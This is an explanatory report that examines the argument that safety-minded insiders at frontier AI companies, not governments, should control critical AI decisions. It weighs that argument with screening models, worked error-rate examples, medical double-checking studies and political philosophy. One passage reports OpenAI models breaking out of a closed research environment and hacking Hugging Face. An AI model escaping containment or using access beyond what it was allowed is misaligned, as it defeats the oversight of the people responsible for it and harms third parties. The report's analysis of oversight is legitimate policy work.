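# The argument that AI safety insiders should keep control from governments

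## What the argument says and who makes it

The handful of companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, are known as frontier AI companies. Some of the people who run them, or who work on safety inside them, think the technology could do catastrophic harm. Some also doubt that governments would handle it well, because they regard governments as slow, ignorant of the technology, or dangerous in their own right. Together, these beliefs support the argument that safety-minded people inside the companies should keep control of the critical decisions, because governments would make worse ones.

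This report calls the argument the insider argument. *Insiders* are the people in an organisation building a dangerous technology who decide how to make and use it. An *outside institution* is any body that insiders do not control, such as a legislature, a regulator, a court, an inspectorate or an independent auditor. Much of the dispute is about *accountability*, the duty to explain decisions to someone who can overrule or punish the decision-maker.

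### What the companies decide now

Staff at frontier AI companies decide how large a model to train and on what data, which dangers to test for, and how bad a result would have to be for them to hold a model back. They also decide who may buy access and for what purposes. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests each new version of Claude, the company's model, especially to see whether it could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. As of November 2025, Congress had not required commercial developers to run such tests, which left the companies largely to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

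For example, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a closed research environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that some of OpenAI's largest training runs remained on hold, and that the company had concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks, a rating on OpenAI's own scale.

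AI companies make most decisions themselves, but governments sometimes limit their discretion. California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025, and in June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

### What they could give up

A company can yield one part of this control and keep the rest. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) lists thirteen groups of measures the US government might use to gain influence over AI companies. These measures fall fairly naturally under five things a company can yield.

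| What the company yields | What the outside institution can then do | An example from Cheng and Katzke |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn what the company is training and what went wrong | Compulsory reports on very large training runs |
| Inspection | Look for itself, and check what the company reports | Permanent government liaisons inside a company, like the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants |
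| A veto | Stop an action, but not order one | Government approval before a large training run starts |
| Command over use | Direct who gets a model and for what | A government agency as the sole distributor |
| Ownership | Hold the shares and appoint the managers | A complete buyout |

The steps do not always come in this order. A government can control how AI is used without owning any shares, as the restriction on Fable 5 showed, and it can hold a minority stake that gives it little say. Information alone does not make anyone accountable either, since an official can read a company's reports without having the power to overrule its decisions.

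Cheng and Katzke expected US officials to tighten control of frontier AI gradually as worries about national security grew, rather than take it over in a single state project like the Manhattan Project, as many people predicted. In one of their scenarios, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of researchers with huge salaries, and the US government responds by restricting where key researchers may work and travel. In another, set in 2035, a biotechnology start-up finds that its AI system can design viruses to target chosen ethnic groups, and the government buys the whole firm. They thought the government was unlikely to nationalise the large AI companies outright, because Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars, a takeover would meet fierce legal and political resistance, and American officials tend to believe in private competition. These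 obstacles look smaller the more frightened officials are, and a company's value would probably not deter a president who thought it held a decisive weapon. Cheng and Katzke were forecasting these measures and endorsed none of them.

By 2026 the subject had spread beyond specialist forums. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* credits that year's quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic with bringing it to public attention, and warns that the word "nationalization" can hide as much as it explains. That matters because the insider argument looks stronger than it is when the choice is all or nothing. If the only alternative to company control is seizure by the state, every good objection to seizure also becomes an objection to inspectors. When there are five separate options, anyone who distrusts governments has to say which of them a government would abuse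 or bungle.

### The premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI could do extreme harm, some of it irreversible, so bad decisions about it may be extraordinarily costly.
2. Insiders understand the technology better than outside institutions do.
3. Governments are too slow or too unskilled to make these decisions well, or would misuse the power to make them.
4. The insiders in question care about safety and would act on that concern.
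5. Therefore these insiders should keep the critical decisions, at least for now.

Suppose a half-trained model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The people training it would find out first and could stop the run the same afternoon. A legislature would need to hold hearings and pass a bill, and a defence ministry that heard the news might want the capability for itself. If the people training the model would also give up revenue to prevent a disaster, then moving the decision to a government loses time and knowledge, and may put the model in worse hands.

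Someone could still accept all four premises and reject the conclusion. The premises compare insiders deciding alone with a government deciding alone. They leave open the option of letting the company decide while someone else can veto its decisions. "For now" also needs an end date, or at least an event that would end the insiders' control. Without one, a temporary exception can last as long as the insiders like.

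The argument depends on its fourth premise more than it seems to. The premise covers only insiders who care about safety, but executives at every frontier company can claim to care, and outsiders with no right to look inside have little way to tell which claims are true. Insiders who do care may also find it hard to act accordingly. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke on a podcast in February 2026 of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". That same month Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. One resignation letter proves little about a company of thousands, but it is testimony from the sort of person the premise describes. The money at stake has grown since. By August,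 according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cites, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Slow, incompetent, malign

The third premise combines three complaints about governments, and people who make the argument often shift from one to another. The complaints need to be separated because each requires a different remedy.

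The most common complaint is that governments move too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei likened political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one coherent line of code, and that they now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Elsewhere he has said that the computation that goes into the models doubles every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold over the two years of a Congress.

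A slow legislature may still be wise and honest. It needs a regulator with standing powers and short deadlines, which can respond to a new danger without waiting for a new statute. It also needs more time, and the companies are part of the problem because they set the pace that lawmakers have to match. Amodei has come close to saying this. According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he said in September that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. No single company can secure that time if its rivals keep going, but a slowdown across the industry would help Congress as much as it helped the engineers.

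A separate charge against governments is incompetence. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog *Maximum Progress*, cites a 2023 Senate hearing with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs. One senator's remark is weak evidence about a whole government. But if ignorance is the problem, the remedy is to hire people who understand the technology and give them access to it, which requires companies to share information and allow inspections. Insiders who complain that officials are ignorant but refuse to share information help prolong the problem.

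The most serious charge is that governments would misuse AI deliberately, or that their incentives would push them to misuse it whatever individual officials wanted. Tabarrok (2024) makes this case at length in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. He argues that politicians have little reason to weigh the harm from a global catastrophe, because most of it would fall outside their own country and after the next election, but strong reasons to please organised groups at home and outdo rival states. He therefore expects governments to regulate civilian AI while racing to build it into their armies. He cites nuclear technology as a precedent, since governments restricted civilian nuclear power so heavily that the industry stagnated, yet raced each other to build nuclear weapons. He also warns reformers who think they can steer the state that the laws they win may work against their aims. The American environmental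 movement of the 1970s won sweeping laws, including the National Environmental Policy Act, which now obstruct clean energy. He writes that oil and gas projects have exemptions from the act that solar and wind farms lack.

A fair reply to the military part of this is that a state can arm itself eagerly without regulating private companies at all, so leaving the companies alone does not keep AI out of the armed forces. As long as commercial work drives the basic science, rules that slow the companies would also slow military uses. Tabarrok's general point about incentives still holds, and it suggests a remedy quite unlike the other two, which is to limit what any one government body may do. For example, a body could have the power to veto but not to command, or courts could review its decisions.

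These remedies can conflict. Giving a small agency broad discretion to act quickly helps if the government is merely slow, but it is one of the worst remedies if the government might abuse that power. Better access to the companies' secrets would make the government better informed, but would also make a tyrannical government more powerful. So making all three complaints does not make the case three times as strong. Anyone who makes them all has to say which fault they fear most, and from which part of the government.

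### Who says it, and how firmly

Amodei is the insider most often associated with the argument, but his record is more mixed than that suggests. In November 2025 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

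Three months later, Amodei was defending Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire with no human involvement. He estimated that the company had agreed to 98 or 99 per cent of the uses the military wanted. Hours after the defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked him why a private firm should have more say than the Pentagon. His answer, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, is about as near as he comes to the insider argument. He said that the matter was Congress's job in the long run, but that Congress did not move fast, and for the moment it was Anthropic's people "who see this technology on the front line".

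He gave other reasons in the same interview, not all of which belong to the insider argument. One was that a private company may choose what to sell and the Pentagon may buy from someone else, which would be equally true of a firm that knew nothing about safety. Another was that Anthropic is a good judge of what its models can do reliably. This reason does rest on inside knowledge, and it supports the refusal over autonomous weapons. He did not oppose such weapons permanently, and had offered to help the military develop prototypes. The same reason gives much weaker support to the refusal over surveillance. An engineer may be the first to notice that AI can turn purchased data on millions of people into political profiles, but engineering knowledge doesn't settle whether the state should be free to do this where the law still permits it.

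Kent also identified a weakness in "for now". If the technology keeps moving at this pace, she said, the government will never catch up. Amodei answered that "there's only catching up once", because there are only a few issues, and he had named two. That is plausible for those two, but less so for a technology that he himself describes as growing exponentially, which may well raise more. Still, he did not ask for the power to be permanent. He called the situation "not tenable" in the long term and said that Congress needed to act.

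His proposals since then also favor outside oversight. Anthropic published a regulatory framework with the June essay that called for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In an ABC News interview that month, described in Leath's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026), he called for government intervention, including a narrow power for officials to block the deployment of unsafe technology. In September he urged competitors to accept outside evaluators, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for competitors to agree to "third-party evaluators"* (2026). He also said, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, a remark that is hard to reconcile with a general plea to trust insiders. Amodei accepts that the stakes are extreme,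 that his staff see things first and that Congress is slow. On that basis he claims a temporary right to refuse certain uses, while asking for outside powers over his own company.

An older document shows insiders reserving decisions for themselves without arguing that they should. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. TechEmails reproduces the message, a document from Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. On June 24 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and that where it was not obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". The five were Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. Musk answered,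 "Agree on all." By November, in an email that OpenAI has since published, the plan had become a draft rule requiring the consent of the organisation's board before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

The plan left doubtful cases to the founders and their friends by default, and no outside institution had a part in deciding them. But Altman was sketching a charity that did not yet exist, and he did not claim that five people would judge better than a government. In the May email he had promised that the project would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". The June email also mentions a letter on regulation, which he thought it best to hold back until the project was under way.

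Tabarrok approaches the argument from the opposite side. He gives the most pessimistic version of the third premise but does not endorse the fourth, writing that private incentives are "far from perfect" and may push progress too fast. He concludes that fear of AI does not by itself justify more government involvement, but he does not say that the insiders deserve to rule.

The strongest claim in circulation is attributed to Amodei, and Anthropic denies it. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Baker took this to describe a future in which Anthropic and the US government alone would decide who got access to very powerful AI. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks,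 a host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, noted that Amodei had not addressed the claim directly in his own long reply on X. Sacks appears to be right, judging by Kahn's account, but the lack of a direct answer is poor evidence that Amodei made the remark. Because Baker was also only repeating what others had told him, the claim cannot be treated as Amodei's view.

The reply dealt mostly with regulation. Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it should oversee. He said the company was using fear to win rules that only it could easily meet. Amodei answered that Anthropic tried to design proposals that slowed frontier companies and spared smaller ones, for example by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. According to Fortune (2026), he also called the choice between regulation, with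 its risk of concentrated power, and wide distribution of AI a false one. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running the models takes so much computing. Sacks wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to distribute widely, while Sacks's own side thought it "too powerful to centralize". Even in Baker's account, though, the government would have shared in the decision, and everyone else would have been shut out, including the courts, other countries and the public.

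## When a less competent check still reduces risk

A government veto may reduce risk even if governments are worse at judging AI systems than the companies that build them. A less competent reviewer can still catch some of the companies' mistakes, just as a proofreader can find misprints in a book she could not have written.

### Two judges in a row

Anyone who screens projects will accept some bad ones and reject some good ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) asked how the arrangement of the screeners affects the total number of these errors. In what they called a hierarchy, a project needs approval from two bureaus in turn. In a polyarchy, two firms screen projects separately and either can go ahead alone, so one firm can still accept a project that the other rejected.

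Let p be the chance that a single judge approves a given project. If the two judges are equally good and err independently, a hierarchy approves the project with probability p², and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is the chance that the judges disagree. A hierarchy therefore approves fewer bad projects and fewer good ones, wherever one draws the line between good and bad.

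In the 1985 version of the paper, Sah and Stiglitz point out that the choice between a polyarchy and a hierarchy depends on the projects that split the judges. A polyarchy accepts these projects, so it is better if they do more good than harm on average. If they do more harm, it is better to reject them, as a hierarchy does. For most consumer products, accepting them is probably better, since a flop mainly hurts the firm that made it. But the case for rejecting them grows stronger the more harm a bad release does, so the insider argument's own premise of extreme harm supports requiring a second approval.

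### A worked example

According to the insider argument, companies judge safety better than governments do, so this invented example gives the company lower error rates. Of 1,000 AI systems awaiting release, 200 are unsafe. The company wrongly clears 10% of the unsafe systems and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones. The government wrongly clears 40% of the unsafe systems and wrongly blocks 30% of the safe ones. We assume for now that their errors are independent.

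The table compares four ways of deciding whether to release a system. One is a *two-approval rule*, which allows release only if both the company and the government approve.

| Who decides | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 20 (2%) | 80 (8%) |
| Government alone | 80 (8%) | 240 (24%) |
| Both must approve | 8 (0.8%) | 296 (29.6%) |
| Either can release | 92 (9.2%) | 24 (2.4%) |

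The government alone does worse than the company on both counts, so there is no case for replacing the company with the government. But under the two-approval rule, an unsafe system is released only if both the company and the government miss it, which happens with 4% of the 200 unsafe systems (10% of 40%). A safe system is released only if both approve it, which happens 63% of the time.

Adding the government's check to the company's prevents 12 bad releases and blocks 216 more safe systems. The two-approval rule is therefore better than the company alone if a bad release costs more than 18 times as much as a wrongful block. In general, the threshold is

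(share safe × share of those the company clears × share the government blocks) ÷ (share unsafe × share of those the company clears × share the government catches),

which here is (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6) = 18.

Whether a ratio of 18 is hard to reach depends on the danger. If a wrongful block means some months of lost sales and a bad release could help someone spread a deadly virus, the true ratio is surely far above 18. If a bad release can do no worse than embarrass the company, the rule gives up a great deal to prevent very little harm. This is a reason to require a second approval for a few dangerous capabilities and not for ordinary products.

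Now suppose that commercial pressure makes the company less careful, so it clears 30% of unsafe systems instead of 10%. It would release 60 of them on its own and 24 under the two-approval rule. The check now prevents 36 bad releases for the same 216 extra blocks, so the threshold falls to 6. The government's check is worth more only because the company's judgement has become worse.

Insiders can fairly reply that a company that wants fewer bad releases can be stricter. Suppose each judge sees a danger score for every system, and the scores of safe and unsafe systems follow bell curves of equal width. A company as good as the one in the example could then cut its miss rate from 10% to 4%, the same as under the two-approval rule, by blocking about 21% of safe systems, compared with 37% under that rule. So a skilled company that is willing to be strict can do better alone than under the crude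 version of the rule.

But outsiders cannot easily see how strict the company is, and the company loses revenue on every sale it turns down. The government can also block fewer safe systems by using its veto only when its evidence of danger is strong. On the same bell-curve assumption, a government that vetoed only 5% of safe systems would still catch about 19% of the unsafe ones, and the threshold would drop from 18 to about 9. A government that judges safety poorly can therefore be more useful with a narrow veto than with a broad one.

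The last row of the table shows the risk of giving the government more than a veto. If the government could also release systems over the company's objection, it could release the 128 systems that the company would block and the government would clear, and 72 of those are unsafe. A less competent judge can therefore be unfit to order releases even when its power to block them is useful.

### Less-trained readers of mammograms

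Cancer screening offers an example of less-trained staff checking experts. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, studied 106,093 breast X-rays in the Netherlands. Pairs of radiographers, the staff who take the images, read each X-ray first. Radiologists, who are specialist doctors, then read it without knowing the radiographers' assessments. One radiologist alone would have detected 63.9% of the cancers and sent 1.24% of women for further tests. Adding the radiographers and referring every woman anyone flagged would have raised detection to 75.2% and referrals to 1.96%.

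In practice the radiologists made the final decision. They re-examined 713 X-rays that only the radiographers had flagged, referred 122 of the women, and found 36 cancers. Referring the other 591 women as well would have found 28 more. Letting experts overrule the weaker judges thus kept over half of the benefit with about a sixth of the referrals. That may be a sensible trade-off for a screening programme, but it looks less sensible the worse a single missed case would be.

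Even a second reader with the same training raises false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 digital mammograms, the second reader found 82 more cancers and recalled 612 more women.

These studies show that an extra judge can help in the way the model predicts, but they provide little evidence of how well government officials would judge AI. The radiographers had relevant training and looked at the same images as the doctors, and neither group stood to make money from a clean result. An official who has to judge an AI model from its developer's own report is in a much worse position.

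### When the errors coincide

If the government knows only what the company tells it, the two will tend to make the same mistakes. A danger the company's tests miss will not appear in its report, so the official reading the report will miss it too. In the extreme case, the two-approval rule still lets through all 20 unsafe systems the company would have released, and the second approval adds only delay and perhaps some wrongful refusals.

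The company and the government can miss the same dangers even if nobody hides anything, because some dangers are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose the government catches 60% of unsafe systems overall but only 30% of those the company missed. It would then refuse safe and unsafe systems at the same rate, so requiring its approval would reduce risk only by blocking some releases at random. The threshold in the example would rise from 18 to 36.

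Checks in hospitals can easily lose their independence. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li, Raban and their colleagues watched nurses give medication in a children's hospital, where the rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the observed doses. The second nurse checked only 36 of these independently. For 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The required checks did not significantly reduce errors, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked voluntarily, but those nurses may be more careful anyway.

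The hospital was doing well by the usual measure, since staff followed the rule more than 90% of the time. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose directly with the original order before hearing the first nurse's conclusion. The equivalent for AI is for officials to test the model themselves before reading the company's results.

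A company can also steer an official without lying. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, consider a prosecutor who wants convictions and a rational judge who wants the truth. The prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing which evidence to gather, even though the judge knows the prosecutor is doing this. A company that chooses its own safety tests is in a position similar to the prosecutor's.

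Ignorance can also make an approver refuse too often. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who picks one policy from a set that only he can see, and an approver who may be unable to evaluate it. In the main example, there are eight policies and the approver has a one-in-four chance of understanding the proposal. The proposer offers something that benefits both sides about 84% of the time. Yet an approver who does not understand the proposal accepts it only about 17% of the time. This caution is justified, because accepting more often would tempt the proposer to offer policies that benefit only himself. Overall, about two-thirds of proposals fail.

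Both sides can benefit when the approver is more likely to understand a proposal, mainly because more good proposals pass. A company that complains about ignorant officials may therefore gain by educating them, even though educated officials would also catch more of its bad proposals. This result is theoretical and depends on the two sides having mostly shared interests.

### When the first judge relaxes

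A second check can change how the first judge behaves. Sah and Stiglitz found that each bureau in a hierarchy should apply a lower standard than a firm in a polyarchy, because it knows that somebody else is checking too. This is harmless if both bureaus want the best overall result, but a company that wants to ship its product may lower its standard much further. In the worked example, the government clears 40% of unsafe systems. If the company came to rely on the government and cleared 25% of unsafe systems instead of 10%, the two judges together would clear 25% of 40%, or 10%, the same share the company used to clear alone.

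After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the political scientist Scott Sagan raised the same worry about nuclear sites, warning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make a site less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons: a fault that all the guards share, guards who leave the work to each other, and managers who take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of the three.

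Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another but showed that the result depends heavily on the assumed size of the effect. In Sagan's model of shirking, each extra guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness, and a force of six guards is useless. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force becomes far stronger than it ever does in Sagan's model and never collapses. Nobody had public data showing which was closer to the truth. Bunn also pointed out that more guards make it possible to require two people wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe, as people who handle nuclear weapons routinely do.

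### When a second approval does harm

The example assumes that releasing a system is dangerous and holding it back is safe. Suppose a company finds that a model already in use is helping attackers and wants to withdraw it. If withdrawal needed two approvals, and both judges blocked justified withdrawals as often as they blocked safe releases, 37% of justified withdrawals would stall. Either party should therefore be able to stop a system without the other's approval. This is consistent with requiring two approvals for a release, which also lets either party block it.

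Releasing a model can also protect people. If attackers are already exploiting flaws in hospital software, a model that finds and repairs those flaws does more good today than in three months, and people can die if a government takes too long, even if it reaches the right decision. Treating silence as consent after a deadline would help, but an overworked agency would then approve everything by default. It may be better to let a company give such a model to a limited group of defenders immediately and require a second approval only for wider release.

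The model covers people who make mistakes, but not officials who are dishonest. A dishonest official might refuse a safe system to punish a company for its politics, or hold up its next product until it agrees to something unrelated. Vetoes used this way let officials give companies orders. An official who can block every system a company makes may be able to force it to supply one it thinks is unsafe, which brings back the bad bargain in the last row of the table. Written reasons, narrow legal grounds and a quick appeal to a court make such abuse harder, but they help only where courts are independent and the company can survive the wait.

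### Several companies, any of which can go ahead

The discussion so far has involved only one company. In reality, several companies are building similar systems, and each can decide to release one. This is a polyarchy, which creates a problem even if all the companies are skilled and sincere.

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is far too optimistic. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century, but it took only one, the landowner Thomas Austin, who thought in 1859 that a few rabbits could do little harm.

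If each of N companies has an independent chance p of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For five companies that each err 5% of the time, that is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If a government that misses 40% of dangers can veto all five, and its errors are independent of theirs, the risk falls to about 9%. The veto removes more than half of the risk even though the government is eight times as likely as any one company to miss a danger.

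The 23% figure assumes that the companies' errors are independent. Companies that hire from the same small pool and run similar tests will share many blind spots, which would bring the risk closer to 5%. But officials who rely on those tests would share the blind spots too.

Bostrom and colleagues show that sincere people can correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before acting. In their model, someone deciding alone should act whenever the benefits seem to exceed the harms. With four independent agents, each should wait until the apparent net benefit is as large as the typical error in its own estimate. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If everyone agreed that only the tallest person could decide, the group would lose its bias towards acting, even if that person were no wiser than the rest. An outside institution can therefore reduce this risk by being the only decision-maker,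 regardless of its skill.

The same curse applies in reverse to vetoes. If any one of five bodies can block a release, and each wrongly blocks 5% of good ones, about 23% of good releases are blocked. Sah and Stiglitz later extended their formulas to any number of judges and required approvals, according to *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026). In the worked example, adding a third approver as inaccurate as the government would stop about five more unsafe systems and block about 151 more safe ones. The third approver would wrongly block over 31 safe systems for each unsafe one it stopped, compared with 18 for the second. A single national veto does not end the curse either, because companies elsewhere can still release systems under the most permissive government.

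The usual objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists people who did great good by defying those around them. They include Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not favour their principle, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. These are strong examples against deferring to authority in general, but they are weaker support for AI companies doing the same, because Semmelweis could not have done irreversible harm to the whole world by being wrong. The essay also names Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who held back a step towards nuclear war in 1983 by judging a missile warning to be false. A rule that lets either party stop an action protects people in his position.

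Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes a better objection, which is that society often deals with the curse already. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. Where regulation is flawed, he says, companies have to take on more of the responsibility. Insiders can fairly quote him in favour of relying on their own judgement, but he wants that judgement to be extra cautious.

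*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivalry between companies and finds that when a company thinks its safety work is better than its rival's, fearing a disaster more gives it more reason to race. This goes beyond the original curse, which needs only honest errors. It also makes the fourth premise of the insider argument less reassuring, since several companies can each believe they are the most careful, and at most one of them can be right.

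A government's incompetence is thus a reason to keep its veto narrow and to prevent it from replacing the insiders or overriding their refusals. To justify giving it no veto at all, insiders would have to show that it would block safe systems about as often as dangerous ones, that the harm at stake is too small to justify the delays, or that officials would abuse the power in ways courts could not restrain.

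## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Error rates show who would decide well, but they don't establish a right to decide. Legitimacy concerns whether someone may make a decision that binds or endangers other people, and whether those people have a duty to go along with it. An insider could be right about every AI model and still lack legitimacy, just as a neighbour who knows that a man is guilty has no right to imprison him.

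### Dahl's guardians

*Guardianship* is rule by people thought to know best, whether or not the ruled consent. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought nuclear weapons made the best case for it. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture he gave in Chile under military rule, traces the idea from Plato and Confucius to Lenin's vanguard party. It draws on his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. Dahl would not dismiss guardianship merely because brutal regimes had used the idea, since they had used democratic ideas too. Its defenders say that nuclear specialists have the knowledge these decisions require and enough virtue, by which Dahl meant the ability and will to pursue the public good. If the present specialists fall short, defenders argue, a state could find and train better ones.

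Dahl replied that technical knowledge covers only part of the decision. Someone also has to judge whether a country may threaten a massacre to prevent one, which targets it may aim at, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. He saw no reason to think the few people who set nuclear policy were especially good at such questions, and thought their training might even dull their moral sense.

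He also doubted the technical judgements, because many rest on hunches about how the world works. American planners put several warheads on each missile, each with its own target. Critics using little more than common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did, which made arms control harder. The official in charge of the briefcase with the president's nuclear codes from Johnson's time to Carter's wrote that no president could open it. These cases are evidence against trusting experts, but the experts worked for elected presidents, so people who distrust governments can cite them too.

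Dahl's best example is a choice between two nuclear strategies that expertise can't settle, even if the experts make no mistakes. The first offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but a war would kill nearly every American. The second makes war more likely, but a war would kill about a quarter of them. AI involves similar choices. A company may know better than anyone how much its model helps a novice make a pathogen, yet have no special knowledge of how many months of delay to medical research are worth accepting to avoid a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an epidemic.

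Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, objects that governing takes virtues and skills that some people will always have more of than others. That is surely true, but it does not identify those people, and Dahl's complaint was that nobody had found a satisfactory way to choose guardians, train them, or remove the ones who failed. For this reason he distinguished guardianship from delegation, since people can take back a decision they have delegated but their only recourse against guardians is revolution.

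Dahl's historical evidence came largely from dictatorships, and a company that pays taxes and obeys court orders is very different from a dictatorship. His argument therefore applies to insiders only when they make decisions that nobody else can reverse. Such decisions may be rare for now, but releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) is one, because nobody can recall the copies.

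### Experts and bosses

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. Even a skilled doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), published by Cato Unbound, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, Catholics could rule everyone else provided Catholicism was true, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to judge whether it was.

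Estlund's opponent in that debate, the economist Bryan Caplan, answered in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" seems a far better reason than "because there are more of us". But Estlund's case does not rest on numbers. He compares democracy to a proper jury trial, which tends to reach the right verdict through a procedure that people with very different views can accept. A jailer who privately believes a convict is innocent still may not open the cell. Fairness alone is not enough for Estlund, because flipping a coin between two laws would be fair, yet nobody would feel bound by the result. He does not ask for everyone's agreement, since the objections of the crazy or vicious carry no weight, but he thinks reasonable people will always be able to dispute who the experts are. They may suspect that the experts share a bias nobody has yet thought to test for. This suspicion is easier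 to state about AI companies, because many of their staff own shares.

Insiders can fairly reply, in partial answer, that Estlund is discussing coercion. A company that declines to sell a product coerces nobody, so it needs no more authority than a printer who turns down a job. But releasing a dangerous model exposes people who never bought it or agreed to the risk, and shutting down a rival by force is plainly coercion. The insiders' knowledge is a weaker justification by itself when a decision imposes more on strangers.

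In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) argues that nobody should have to submit to high-stakes decisions made incompetently or by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. His argument seems at first to support the insiders. If a jury ignores the evidence and convicts, he says, the defendant owes the verdict no respect, even if it happens to be correct and most other juries are careful. Brennan applies the principle to police officers, judges, ministers and voters, and concludes that citizens should have to show some competence before they may vote, perhaps by passing an exam.

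Brennan avoids the fallacy Estlund identified. He argues that incompetence disqualifies people from power, but leaves open who, if anyone, should replace them. A senator's ignorance would therefore not give a chief executive the right to decide. Brennan also grants that reasonable people could object to any particular exam for voters, which makes his own system somewhat unjust, though in his view less unjust than letting everybody vote. AI insiders have not passed even a disputed exam. They hold their positions because they founded a company or were hired by one. Brennan's principle would also count against a company that rushed a safety decision to meet a launch date.

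*Authority and Expertise* raises a further difficulty. It treats an expert's authority as a remedy for the unreliability of the people who obey. The remedy works only if those people do not face much the same problem in deciding whom to obey, but a public that cannot judge AI models is hardly better at judging the people who build them.

### Doing right in secret

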